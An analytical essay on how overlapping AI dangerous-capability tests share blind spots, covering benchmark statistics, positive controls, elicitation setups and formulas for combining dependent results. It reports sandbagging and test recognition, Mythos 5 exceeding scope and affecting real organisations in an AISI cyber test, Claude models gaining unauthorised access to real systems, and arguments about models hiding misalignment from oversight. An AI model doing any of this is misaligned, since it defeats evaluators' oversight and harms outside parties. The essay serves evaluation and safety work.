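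If most questions in a test are already easy for every current model, a gain of a few points may come entirely from the hard ones, and the total score understates how much has changed. Two such tests that share their hard questions would also overlap more than a count of all shared questions suggests, because only the hard ones still distinguish between current models.

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted an item response theory model to 29 AI models' answers to the 1,273 questions in WMDP's biology section. Of the six benchmarks they studied, this section had the greatest relative spread in discrimination, which means that a small share of its questions provides most of the information for telling models apart.

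### Eight safety benchmarks and 192 models

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, covering 192 models and 5,255 questions from eight benchmarks. These benchmarks test behaviour, not dangerous capability. Five test whether a model refuses harmful requests, one tests whether it wrongly refuses harmless ones, one covers sensitive health requests, and one tests whether its answers are true.

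The researchers collected one response from each model to each question and dropped questions on which all models did the same. They estimated every model's ability on each benchmark separately, then ran a factor analysis of the eight abilities for the 134 models with complete scores. A single factor explained only 47 percent of the variance and fitted poorly. Three factors, which the researchers called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 percent.

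Scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89, so an average of all eight scores would count much the same behaviour twice. Both had strong negative correlations with the benchmark that measures how often models wrongly refuse requests. A model that refuses everything does well on the first two and badly on the third, which an average would not show.

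The contextual harm factor may partly reflect how answers were marked. It rests mainly on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which have a correlation of 0.58. They are also the only two of the eight marked by searching answers for set strings of text, so this shared method could account for some of the correlation. Marking both again with another kind of judge would be a way to check. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that the factor names only summarise the pattern of loadings, and that they can't settle whether two factors or three is right.

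The study also measured how few questions are needed to estimate the models' abilities. On models held back from the fitting, a fixed set of 25 questions for refusal strictness produced almost the same ranking as the full set, with a correlation of 0.94. Random sets of 25 did nearly as well, at 0.90, so most of the other questions were redundant for ranking models. However, any flaw in the full test carries over to the short one, and the researchers note that reproducing a benchmark's score does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in use.

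Estimates for individual questions were less stable. The researchers split the models into two halves and fitted each half separately. On AdvBench, the 25 questions that looked most discriminating in one half kept only 28 percent of their discrimination in the other. With statistical constraints to limit extreme values, they kept 68 percent. The sample of 192 models is small compared with human exams, which often have thousands of test-takers.

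Item response theory can also detect suspicious patterns of answers, such as a model failing easy questions and passing hard ones. To test this, the researchers instructed models to be extra cautious because they were being evaluated. The method flagged at least 90 percent of the runs when the instruction applied only to one category of question or only after a trigger phrase. It flagged 35 percent when the instruction applied to every question, because a model that changes its behaviour evenly looks like an ordinary model with a different level of ability.

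### How the sample of models changes the answer

All these figures depend on the set of models as well as the set of tests, and a different set of models can reverse them. Among 188 selected models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between scores on a mathematics benchmark and on one that involves reasoning through long stories. Across all 4,576 models, the correlation was about +0.5. The results differed because larger models did better on both benchmarks, and the selected group did not reflect the full range of model sizes.

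The overlap between tests can also change over time. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that one component explained 92 percent of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64 percent among models from late 2024 onwards, some of which specialise in step-by-step reasoning. The earlier group had eight models and the later group had four, so the size of the fall is very uncertain. Pooling old and new models produces high correlations almost automatically, because the new models are stronger at everything.

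When nearly every model gets nearly full marks on a test, the test is saturated and the remaining differences in score are mostly noise. Scores on two saturated tests can therefore show little correlation even if the tests share most of their questions, and an evaluator who relies on that correlation will overestimate how much independent evidence the tests provide. Saturation is common. In Shi and colleagues' study, 13 of the benchmarks were largely saturated, and Ho and Berg report that the publicly described biorisk benchmarks have all saturated quickly.

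The effect of saturation on the effective dimensionality depends on how the analyst scales the scores. Krakauer rescales all benchmarks to have the same variance, which gives the noise in a saturated test as much weight as real differences in the others. Sha and Zhao don't rescale in their analysis of single questions, so a question that everyone answers correctly drops out.

A harder problem is that most of the correlation between tests comes from the models' real abilities. In a sample of half dangerous and half safe models, the eight hypothetical tests have pairwise correlations of 0.45 even when they are conditionally independent. For eight tests with equal correlations *r*, the effective dimensionality is 8 ÷ (1 + 7*r*²), which here is 3.3. But each test should still count in full, because the tests are conditionally independent. Someone who took 3.3 as the number of independent tests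 would wrongly weaken the likelihood ratio of eight clear results from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 45. In a sample of only dangerous models, the same tests would have correlations of zero and an effective dimensionality of 8.

Effective dimensionality is therefore useful for spotting near-copies and deciding which tests to examine more closely. It should not be used in the calculation as the effective number of tests, which is the number of independent tests that would provide as much information as the actual, dependent ones.

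### Look for dependence that ability does not explain

Evaluators need to find conditional dependence. A common approach is to estimate ability, subtract the score it predicts on each test from the actual score, and correlate the differences. Suppose two virology tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on a general factor. The factor alone predicts a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. If the observed correlation is 0.75, the remaining 0.19 needs another explanation.

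The ability estimate should come from tests outside the pair. Subtracting the average of all eight scores makes the remainders negatively correlated, by about −0.14 on average even for tests with no overlap. This can hide a real link between the two tests.

The same check works for single questions, and it is necessary when using item response theory, which assumes that answers are conditionally independent given ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this assumption is more doubtful for some AI benchmarks. When several questions concern one protocol, a fitted model that ignores the link will produce estimates that look more precise than the answers justify.

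Another approach is to remove the effect of something measurable that drives ability. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the large general factor in language model scores is often a stand-in for model size. Zhu reports that when a later version of that work adjusted scores for size, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Developers mostly keep the sizes of the newest models secret, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead, which lowered the first factor's share of the common variance by 14.9 percentage points.

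Two virology tests may remain correlated after an evaluator adjusts for size, date and general reasoning, either because both measure knowledge of virology, as intended, or because they share authors or a grader. The evaluator can't tell which from the correlations alone and has to check the table of shared features. If the remaining correlations are high among tests with the same grader and low among tests of the same subject with different graders, the grader is the likelier cause.

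### When structural and predictive tests disagree

Zhu's study suggests that a test can be worth keeping even if it doesn't form a factor of its own. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds in advance, then tested in two ways whether four benchmarks of paid professional work and multi-step tool use measure anything beyond general ability.

In the structural test, the four economic benchmarks did not load together on a separate factor after adjustment for release date. In the predictive test, each economic benchmark's scores were hidden in turn and predicted from the other eleven benchmarks. The mean squared error was 0.037 lower with a three-factor summary than with a one-factor summary (95 percent interval 0.019 to 0.055), on a scale where the variance of the scores is about 1.

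That modest gain appeared with linear models, which made the smallest errors, but reversed with models based on decision trees. The three-factor summary also predicted the eight other benchmarks better. Zhu concludes that the whole collection contains structure that a single index misses, and that the economic benchmarks share this structure but do not form their own group. When the study hid one economic benchmark, it kept the other three as predictors, so it did not test whether academic benchmarks alone would have been enough.

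For a suite of hazard tests, prediction is often the more practical way to measure overlap. Before giving weight to a new test, an evaluator can try to predict its results from those of the existing tests, checking the predictions on models that were not used to fit them. If the predictions are nearly perfect, the new test adds little information about models like those. Large errors are harder to interpret because they may come from a distinct ability or from noise.

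### Count the misses on models known to be dangerous

The most direct evidence of overlap comes from running two tests on positive controls, which all have the capability, and counting how often both tests miss it. In a mixed sample, tests also agree because some models are dangerous and others are harmless, but that difference doesn't exist among the controls.

Take the earlier example in which the second test catches 83 percent of the dangerous models that the first one caught, but 40 percent of those it missed. Among 100 positive controls, the counts would be:

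| | Second test crossing | Second test clear |
|---|---|---|
| First test crossing | 58 | 12 |
| First test clear | 12 | 18 |

Each test misses 30 of the 100 models. If the misses were independent, both tests would miss 9 of the same models, but they both miss 18. The correlation within this group is 0.43, and all of it is conditional dependence.

A mixed sample of models would not have revealed this. If half the models are dangerous and the tests are independent on harmless ones, the overall correlation in this example is 0.64. Two tests that are independent on both dangerous and harmless models, but catch 85 percent of dangerous models instead of 70 percent, would have a correlation of 0.65. An evaluator who sees only the overall correlation can't tell whether the tests overlap or are independent and catch more dangerous models.

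It is hard to find enough controls. With 20, the expected number of joint misses is about 4 if the tests overlap as above and about 2 if they are independent, and chance could easily account for the difference. Twenty versions of one underlying model would give even less evidence, because they are not independent samples. The controls must also vary in how they acquired the capability and, within the range that counts as dangerous, in how strong it is. If they are all far above the threshold, every test will catch them and the table will contain no misses.

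## Check whether one elicitation setup could blind every test

Counting joint misses on positive controls won't reveal a problem that hides the capability of the model under assessment but not that of the controls. The elicitation setup is an obvious place to look for such a problem, because evaluators often build it once and use it for every test.

### What a shared setup can hide

Missing tools can lower every score at once. If the test software doesn't let a model run code, the model has to work through a design problem in text, even if it could have solved it with a short program, and it may do badly on every task that involves calculation. Poor prompts can have the same effect.

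A small computing budget matters most for long tasks and for tasks that a model can attempt repeatedly. A model that solves a task on 10 percent of attempts has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If the danger level is 50 percent and any success counts, the result is clear with one attempt and crossing with ten, on every test made of such tasks.

Refusals hide a model's ability when evaluators mark them as wrong answers. On OpenAI's biorisk knowledge test, whether GPT-6 Astra's result crossed the threshold depended only on how evaluators scored refusals.

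Evaluators may also test a version that doesn't represent the model they care about. Claude Fable 5 has filters that detect cybersecurity requests and hand them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so Anthropic found that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. Claude Mythos 5, which has no such filters, scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills like exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a security flaw). If an evaluator ran ten cyber tests on Fable 5, the results would agree with one another but would mostly measure Opus 4.8.

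Finally, a model may recognise a test and do worse than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Unlike the other causes, sandbagging can affect every test even if the tests share no tools, authors or questions, as long as the model recognises each one as a test.

Each cause may be unlikely in a careful evaluation, but the chances add up. If five possible causes each have an independent 2 percent chance of hiding a dangerous capability, the chance that at least one does so is 9.6 percent.

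### The limit on eight clear results

A simple formula shows how much such a chance matters. Call the setup blind if it makes every test behave as it would for a harmless model. For a dangerous model, let *c* be the chance that the setup is blind. Let *s* be the chance that a test comes back clear for a harmless model, and *m* the chance that it comes back clear for a dangerous model when the setup works. Apart from the blind spot, the tests are independent. Then

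chance of *k* clear results from a dangerous model = *c* × *s*^*k* + (1 − *c*) × *m*^*k*

chance of *k* clear results from a harmless model = *s*^*k*

Dividing the first line by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

ratio for *k* clear results = *c* + (1 − *c*)(*m*/*s*)^*k*

As *k* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero but *c* stays the same, so the ratio can never fall below *c*, however many tests the evaluators add. In the eight-test example, *s* is 0.95 and *m* is 0.30. The table compares independent tests with tests that have a 10 percent chance of a blind setup.

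| Clear results | Ratio if independent | Ratio if *c* = 0.1 | Chance of danger from even odds, if independent | Chance of danger from even odds, if *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 3.2 | 1 in 2.6 | 24% | 28% |
| 2 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 5.3 | 9% | 16% |
| 4 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 9.2 | 1% | 10% |
| 8 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.01% | 9% |
| 20 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10 | almost zero | 9% |

The first four tests provide nearly all the useful evidence. Even a much smaller *c*, the chance of a blind setup, still greatly weakens the evidence from the full suite. If *c* is 1 percent, eight clear results have a ratio of about 1 in 100, and even a *c* of 1 in 10,000 halves the strength of the evidence, to about 1 in 5,000.

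If *c* was 10 percent and the model is dangerous despite eight clear results, there is a 99.9 percent chance that the setup blinded all eight tests. A ninth test with the same setup would therefore add almost no information, while checking the setup could add a great deal.

Pairwise correlations would give little warning. With *c* at 10 percent, the correlation between any two tests is only 0.16 among dangerous models. Both tests would miss the same 17 percent or so of these models, compared with 13 percent if their misses were independent. But 6.6 percent of dangerous models would get past all eight tests, about 200 times the share if the tests had the same individual miss rates but were independent.

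The limit is less strict if the setup only weakens the tests. Suppose a bad setup still lets each test catch 15 percent of dangerous models, while 5 percent of harmless models give a crossing result, as before. Eight clear results have a ratio of about 1 in 24, and more clear results would slowly lower it.

A blind setup cannot explain a high score, so crossing results lose very little weight as evidence. With *c* at 10 percent, the ratio for one crossing result falls from 14 to 12.7.

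### One policy behind every answer

A model that recognises tests can create a limit of this kind by itself. Kaur considers a model that adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested. The model's true state influences the policy, and the policy produces the answers, which are all the evaluators see. By the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no later step can restore information about the true state that an earlier step has lost. However many tests the evaluators combine, the answers therefore cannot contain more information about the true state than the policy does.

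Suppose that 10 percent of dangerous models follow a policy of looking incapable, and that every harmless model looks incapable because it is. Even an unlimited number of tests could only establish with certainty that the model looks incapable. That appearance is ten times as common among harmless models, so it lowers the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of ten at most. If each halving of the odds counts as one bit of reassurance, the suite can supply at most 3.3 bits, whereas eight independent tests would have supplied 13.3.

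Kaur acknowledges that this argument does not prove exactly how tight the bound is. The argument also assumes that the policy governs every answer. The bound does not apply to a test that the model does not recognise, or to evidence from inside the model if the policy does not affect what researchers find there.

Even after a test, it can be hard to tell whether the model recognised it as a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree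 about whether they improved because of better training or because they recognised they were being evaluated.

That dispute is about behaviour rather than capability, but the difficulty is the same. Both explanations predict good behaviour in a test the model can recognise as one, so repeating such tests cannot show which is right. Evaluators need a test for which the two explanations predict different results.

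### Why separate teams can still miss together

Having different teams write the tests seems like a natural protection. Software engineers hoped to make critical programs more reliable in a similar way, by having several teams write the same program, running all the versions together, and taking the majority answer. The expected gain depended on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

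Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested this assumption. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program used simulated radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To enter the experiment, each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more cases.

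Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of cases. Given their individual failure rates, if they had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, about ten times as often. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

In a preliminary analysis, Knight and Leveson found that every common fault involved programs from both universities, so where the students studied did not explain the overlap. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar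 answers.

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one application. The programs were short, at most about a thousand lines, and mostly written by people with little professional experience. Some supporters of the method criticised the study, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. As an analogy for dangerous capability tests, the experiment shows that people working separately can still make the same mistakes, but we can't use it to estimate how often two biology tests will miss a dangerous capability in the same model.

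Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, provide the mathematics. Their central idea is that some inputs are harder than others for every programmer. In the case of capability tests, the "inputs" are dangerous models, and some are harder to catch than others. Let a model's difficulty, θ, be the chance that a randomly chosen team's test would miss it. If two teams work with no contact at all, the chance that both miss that model is θ². Averaged over all dangerous models,

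joint miss rate = (average θ)² + variance of θ

If two teams' misses were independent, the chance that both miss a dangerous model would be the average miss rate squared. The actual chance is higher by the variance in miss rate across dangerous models, which is zero only if every dangerous model is equally hard to catch. Otherwise, two separate teams will miss the same models more often than independence predicts.

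For example, suppose the average miss rate is 30 percent. If all dangerous models are equally difficult to catch and the tests miss independently, two tests will both miss the same model 9 percent of the time. If tests instead miss half the models 10 percent of the time and the other half 50 percent of the time, the variance in difficulty is 0.04 and the joint miss rate rises to 13 percent. With eight tests, all of them would miss about 1 dangerous model in 15,000 if difficulty were equal, but about 1 in 500 with the mixed difficulties. A blind setup is an extreme case, in which a few models are almost impossible for any test to catch.

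### Positive controls and the strength of each test

Evaluators can check a setup by running the whole suite on positive controls, which are models known to have the capability, with the same tools, budget and marking as for the model under assessment. If a positive control comes back clear on every test, the setup may be blind. Suppose this check exposes a blind setup nine times out of ten and never raises a false alarm. If the setup passes, *c* falls from 10 percent to 1.1 percent, and the ratio for eight clear results improves from 1 in 10 to 1 in 90, which no number of extra tests with the unchecked setup could achieve.

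Positive controls also show how much evidence each test can provide. Let *q*₁ be the chance that a procedure gives a crossing result for a dangerous model, and *q*₀ the chance that it gives one for a harmless model. Kaur defines the procedure's per-trial discrimination as

κ = |log₂[(1 − *q*₁) ÷ (1 − *q*₀)]|

κ is the number of bits of reassurance that one clear result provides. In Kaur's example, an attack campaign succeeds against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones, so κ is 3.17 bits. If a fixed set of prompts draws harmful output from dangerous models once in 1,000 prompts, and from acceptable models half as often, it would take about 4,400 prompts to match one such campaign. If the campaign succeeds equally often against both kinds of model, κ is zero.

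The same measure shows what better elicitation would add to each hypothetical test:

| Elicitation | Crossing rate, dangerous models | Crossing rate, harmless models | Bits from one clear result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker than in the example | 40% | 5% | 0.66 |
| As in the example | 70% | 5% | 1.66 |
| Stronger | 90% | 5% | 3.25 |
| Stronger, but also raises harmless models' scores | 90% | 60% | 2.00 |

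One clear result with strong elicitation is worth nearly five with weak elicitation. The last row shows why evaluators shouldn't judge elicitation only by how far it raises scores, because part of the benefit disappears if they help so much that harmless models also cross the threshold. Kaur notes that *q*₀ is harder to estimate than *q*₁, and suggests that evaluators who can't estimate it use an upper limit instead, which gives a cautious figure for κ.

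Showing that blind spots are rare takes many more controls than finding a setup that never works. Suppose an evaluator runs the eight tests on 20 independent positive controls, and none comes back clear on all eight. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate of complete misses is 14 percent. Harmless models come back clear on all eight tests 66 percent of the time, so the evaluator can only show that the ratio of the first rate to the second is at most about 1 in 5. Supporting a ratio of 1 in 10 would take about 44 controls with no complete miss, and 1 in 100 would take about 450. Assuming the tests are independent gives a ratio of 1 in 10,000, but supporting that would take about 45,000 controls, far more than anyone could build.

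Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion about life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argue that, at very high levels of reliability, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separate versions of a program fail independently, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to replace experiments. An evaluator who reports odds of 1 in 10,000 from eight tests likewise relies on an assumption of independence that nobody has tested at that level.

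Positive controls are also useful only to the extent that they resemble the model under assessment. A cooperative control can reveal missing tools or a short time limit, but it reveals little about sandbagging because it does its best whether or not it recognises the test. Kaur points out that if the model under assessment behaves differently when it infers that it is being evaluated, the rate measured on the control makes a clear result look stronger than it is.

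If evaluators adjust every test until it catches the same few controls, each test improves, but the misses that remain may be more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a similar trade-off in debugging, which makes each program more reliable but may also make the programs less diverse. Evaluators should keep some controls aside and use them only for the final check.

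### Vary the setup and let others test

Changing the setup between tests can lower the limit that a single setup imposes. Suppose the evaluators run four tests in the hypothetical suite with one setup and four with another, and each setup has an independent 10 percent chance of being blind. Eight clear results then have a ratio of about 1 in 84, compared with 1 in 10 for a single setup.

The gain depends on how much the setups still share. If there is also a 3 percent chance that something blinds both setups, such as the model being able to recognise either one, the ratio is about 1 in 24. Using a different setup for each of the eight tests would improve it only to about 1 in 33. After one substantial change, evaluators gain more from addressing the remaining common cause than from making further small changes.

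Varying the elicitation setup works best when the setups have opposite weaknesses. Suppose one test misses 50 percent of dangerous models that rely on tools and 10 percent of the rest, while another misses 10 percent of those that rely on tools and 50 percent of the rest. If the two groups are equally common, each test misses 30 percent of dangerous models overall, but only 5 percent are missed by both, compared with the 9 percent expected if the tests were independent. The general formula replaces the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's result with the covariance between the two tests' difficulties, which is negative here.

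Evaluators can start with the elicitation and model version columns of their table of shared features. If those columns are the same in every row, they can rerun a few tests with more attempts, other tools, or a version that does not refuse. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, a reassuring result is weak evidence of what the model could do with more. SecureBio, an outside tester, varied its setup in this way by using several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra.

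Outside testers help most when they bring their own methods. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests built by the same evaluation partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the open internet. Anthropic found three cases by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which Anthropic noticed only while gathering material for METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI. That set contained the fourth case, from seven months earlier.

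Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts by another method. It scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. The search found the same four cases and no others of similar or greater severity. The wider scan guards against the original omission, but a weakness in Claude's judgment could affect all 9.2 million reviews.

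An outsider who sees only the developer's account is much less independent. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on Anthropic's internal report, so the reviewers could check its reasoning but not look for evidence that Anthropic had overlooked. METR also had extensive non-public data for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

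### Anthropic's argument about hidden capabilities

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) addresses whether a model could hide what it is able or inclined to do. Its main argument about misalignment, meaning harmful aims or behaviour that the developer did not intend, begins with the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic uses to evaluate and control them. Dangerous capability tests are part of that oversight, so a model with strong covert capabilities could make every test in a suite show no dangerous capability.

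*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, calls this the most important claim in the report because many later claims depend on it. In those later claims, Anthropic reasons that if a model had a certain kind of severe misalignment, Anthropic would probably have seen signs of it. It has seen none, so it concludes that this kind of misalignment is unlikely. The argument works only if the model could not hide the signs. In the blind-spot formula, this means Anthropic is claiming that *c* is small. If *c* were 10 percent, no amount of monitoring with the same weakness could lower the odds of misalignment by more than a factor of ten.

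According to the commentary, Anthropic gives four supporting arguments for its view that severe, widespread misalignment has not gone unnoticed:

- Earlier models had similar training, and Anthropic saw no such misalignment in them.
- When researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the resulting behaviour was not subtle.
- A model is very unlikely to behave badly in use without showing similar behaviour in training.
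- Anthropic has stress-tested its alignment assessment and believes that it holds up even when models recognise tests.

The deliberately misaligned models act as positive controls and are the most direct evidence on the list that the methods can detect misalignment. But because their behaviour was obvious, they provide little evidence of how often the methods would miss a subtler case. The commentary's author finds this argument weak by itself but the four arguments together reasonable. However, the four together are weaker than they seem, because the argument from earlier models assumes that Anthropic would have detected misalignment in those models. If models can hide misalignment better than Anthropic believes, the arguments from earlier models and from training could both fail.

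Anthropic itself raises several of these doubts. Among the limitations it lists are that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes, that relevant capabilities may change suddenly as models grow, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than it thinks. The commentary adds that sandbagging is inherently hard to detect, and that Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the AISI incident when it published the report.

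The report also covers an unreleased model, "Model 2", which Anthropic judged slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in its assessment of this model than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete task-based tests no longer captured increases in capability. A whole group of tests can therefore also miss a change together when the model cooperates fully and every tool works.

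## Combine the results without counting shared information twice

Every method of combining test results assumes something about their conditional dependence, and the results alone can't show whether the assumption is right. Suppose two reports, each correct 70 percent of the time, both conclude that a model is dangerous. Starting from even odds, the chance of danger is 70 percent if the second report is a copy of the first, and 84 percent if the two are independent. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, proves that no rule that uses only the reports can be right in both cases. (In a Sybil attack, one participant poses as many.)

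An evaluator therefore has to use outside information, such as the table of shared features and the count of joint misses on positive controls. The choice of method depends on how much the evaluator can learn from it about the dependence between tests. If the dependence is known, the evaluator can include it directly in the calculation, and if it is only estimated, the evaluator should give a range of answers. If it is unknown, the safest methods give up some evidence to remain valid.

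### Full multiplication

Multiplying all the likelihood ratios is correct if the results are conditionally independent. For eight clear results in the hypothetical suite, it gives about 1 in 10,000. An evaluator might defend this method for two or three tests that share no item pool, authors, grader or elicitation setup, and that miss the same positive controls no more often than chance predicts. It is much harder to defend for eight tests, because there are too few controls to check that all eight are jointly independent.

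The product is still worth calculating as a rough limit. If the tests tend to miss the same dangerous models, the chance that every test misses a dangerous model is higher than if the tests were independent, so a set of clear results is less reassuring. If a decision requires a ratio of 1 in 1,000 and multiplying the ratios from four clear results gives only 1 in 100, correcting for overlap won't bring it to 1 in 1,000.

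Double counting can exaggerate danger as well as safety. Two independent crossing results have a combined ratio of 14 × 14, or 196. If the second test merely repeats the first, the ratio is still 14.

### Count each source once

A simple correction is to sort the tests into families that share a source and count one result per family. Suppose the eight tests form two families of four, each with its own item pool and grader. Eight clear results then count as two, and the ratio is (0.30/0.95)², or about 1 in 10. If the odds were even before testing, the chance that the model is dangerous is now 9 percent.

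This calculation treats tests in the same family as copies and tests in different families as independent. It suits families whose tests are nearly identical. It is also a reasonable cautious choice when the families are clearly separate but nobody knows how strongly the tests within each family are related. It does not account for anything that affects both families, such as a shared elicitation setup.

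Evaluators should define the families by where the tests came from, not by how similar they look. Bara tested a program that grouped AI-written reports by the similarity of their text. The average number of groups changed by 1.4 when the reports presented the same evidence differently, but by only 0.04 when the number of real sources changed fourfold. Tests with no recorded source in common may still share an unrecorded one.

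Evaluators should also decide in advance which result will represent each family. Suppose the four tests in a family are in fact independent, and a dangerous model has a 30 percent chance of a clear result on any one chosen beforehand. If an evaluator instead reports the family as clear when any of the four is clear, the chance rises to 76 percent. That family result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.76, so it provides very little reassurance.

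### What counting once throws away

Related tests usually each provide some evidence that the others don't, and counting each source once discards that extra evidence. Shao and colleagues measured the loss in artificial cases where they could calculate the right answer exactly.

Each case has a hidden fact with the value 0 or 1. Two sources observe it independently, and each issues three reports. A source has the right value with probability *a*, and each report flips its source's value with probability *e*. The researchers chose *a* and *e* so that any single report was correct 65 percent of the time. They varied only the dependence δ, the correlation between whether two reports from the same source are correct.

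At δ = 0, the sources are always right and all errors arise separately in the reports, so the reports are independent. At δ = 1, each report matches its source, which is right only 65 percent of the time. At δ = 0.3, a source is right about 75 percent of the time, and each report differs from its source about 20 percent of the time.

Six reports can form 64 patterns. For each pattern, a program adds up the ways it could arise if the hidden fact is 1, does the same for 0, and combines the two totals with the prior probability. Shao and colleagues then scored several shortcuts by their mean squared distance from the correct probability:

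| | δ = 0 | δ = 0.3 | δ = 0.6 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weight of three agreeing reports from one source | 3.00 | 1.70 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| Error from counting every report in full | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Error from counting only each source's first report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0 |
| Error from counting each source's majority once | 0.0188 | 0.0052 | 0.0012 | 0 |

A weight of 1 is the evidence in one independent report, which multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or 1.86. Three agreeing reports multiply the odds by 6.4 if they are independent, by 2.9 at δ = 0.3, by 2.2 at δ = 0.6, and by 1.86 if they are copies. At δ = 0.3, the second report adds a weight of 0.53 and the third adds only 0.18.

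Counting only the first report from each source is worse than ignoring the dependence at δ = 0 and δ = 0.3, but better at δ = 0.6. Counting each source's majority works better than counting its first report at every level below full dependence. This is because reports that split two to one provide exactly as much evidence as one report in favour of the majority, and the first report disagrees with the majority in a third of those splits.

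The majority rule doesn't carry over directly to capability tests. In these artificial cases, reports of 1 and 0 are equally strong evidence. In the eight-test suite, one crossing result multiplies the odds of danger by 14, while one clear result divides them by about 3, so a majority vote could discard the most informative result in a family.

### Convert dependent tests to an effective number

If evaluators can estimate the correlation between tests, they can give partial credit for overlapping ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. For *k* estimates whose errors have equal variance and the same correlation ρ between every pair,

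effective number = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1)ρ]

This is the same calculation as the effective sample size for clustered questions, applied to whole tests. The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many tests there are. For eight clear results, the evaluator raises the single-test ratio of 0.30/0.95 to the power of the effective number:

| Correlation ρ | Effective number of eight tests | Limit with unlimited tests | Ratio for eight clear results |
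|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 | about 1 in 230 |
| 0.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 | about 1 in 20 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | about 1 in 8 (0.13) |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 | about 1 in 4 |

Adding a ninth test at ρ = 0.5 raises the effective number from 1.78 to 1.80, while redesigning the existing eight tests to lower ρ to 0.3 would raise it to 2.6. The table also shows how much the answer depends on ρ, so an evaluator with only a rough estimate of ρ should report the ratio for a range of values.

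Here ρ is the correlation among models with the same true status, not the usually higher correlation across a mixed sample. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* cites an average correlation of 0.60 between forecasts by 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine, and correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 between medical experts. Some of this agreement comes from the experts tracking the same truth, so using these figures directly in the formula would discount the experts too heavily.

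### Two layers of shared error

Bara explains the limit of 1/ρ by considering several reports from one source. Each report's error is the source's own error plus a separate error made in reading the source. Adding reports averages out the reading errors but not the source's error, which every report shares. In this model, ρ is the source's share of the total error variance. For capability tests, a flawed item pool corresponds to the source, so running more tests from that pool makes the result more precise but doesn't remove the error caused by the pool.

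Reading errors can also be correlated, which lowers the limit further. Bara had a small language model read invented memos and estimate a company's revenue. The figures in each memo differed from the true revenue by a random amount. With one estimate from one memo, 94 percent of the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true revenue. With 32 estimates from the same memo, treated as independent, only 26 percent did. With 16 estimates from 16 different memos, also treated as independent, 93 percent did.

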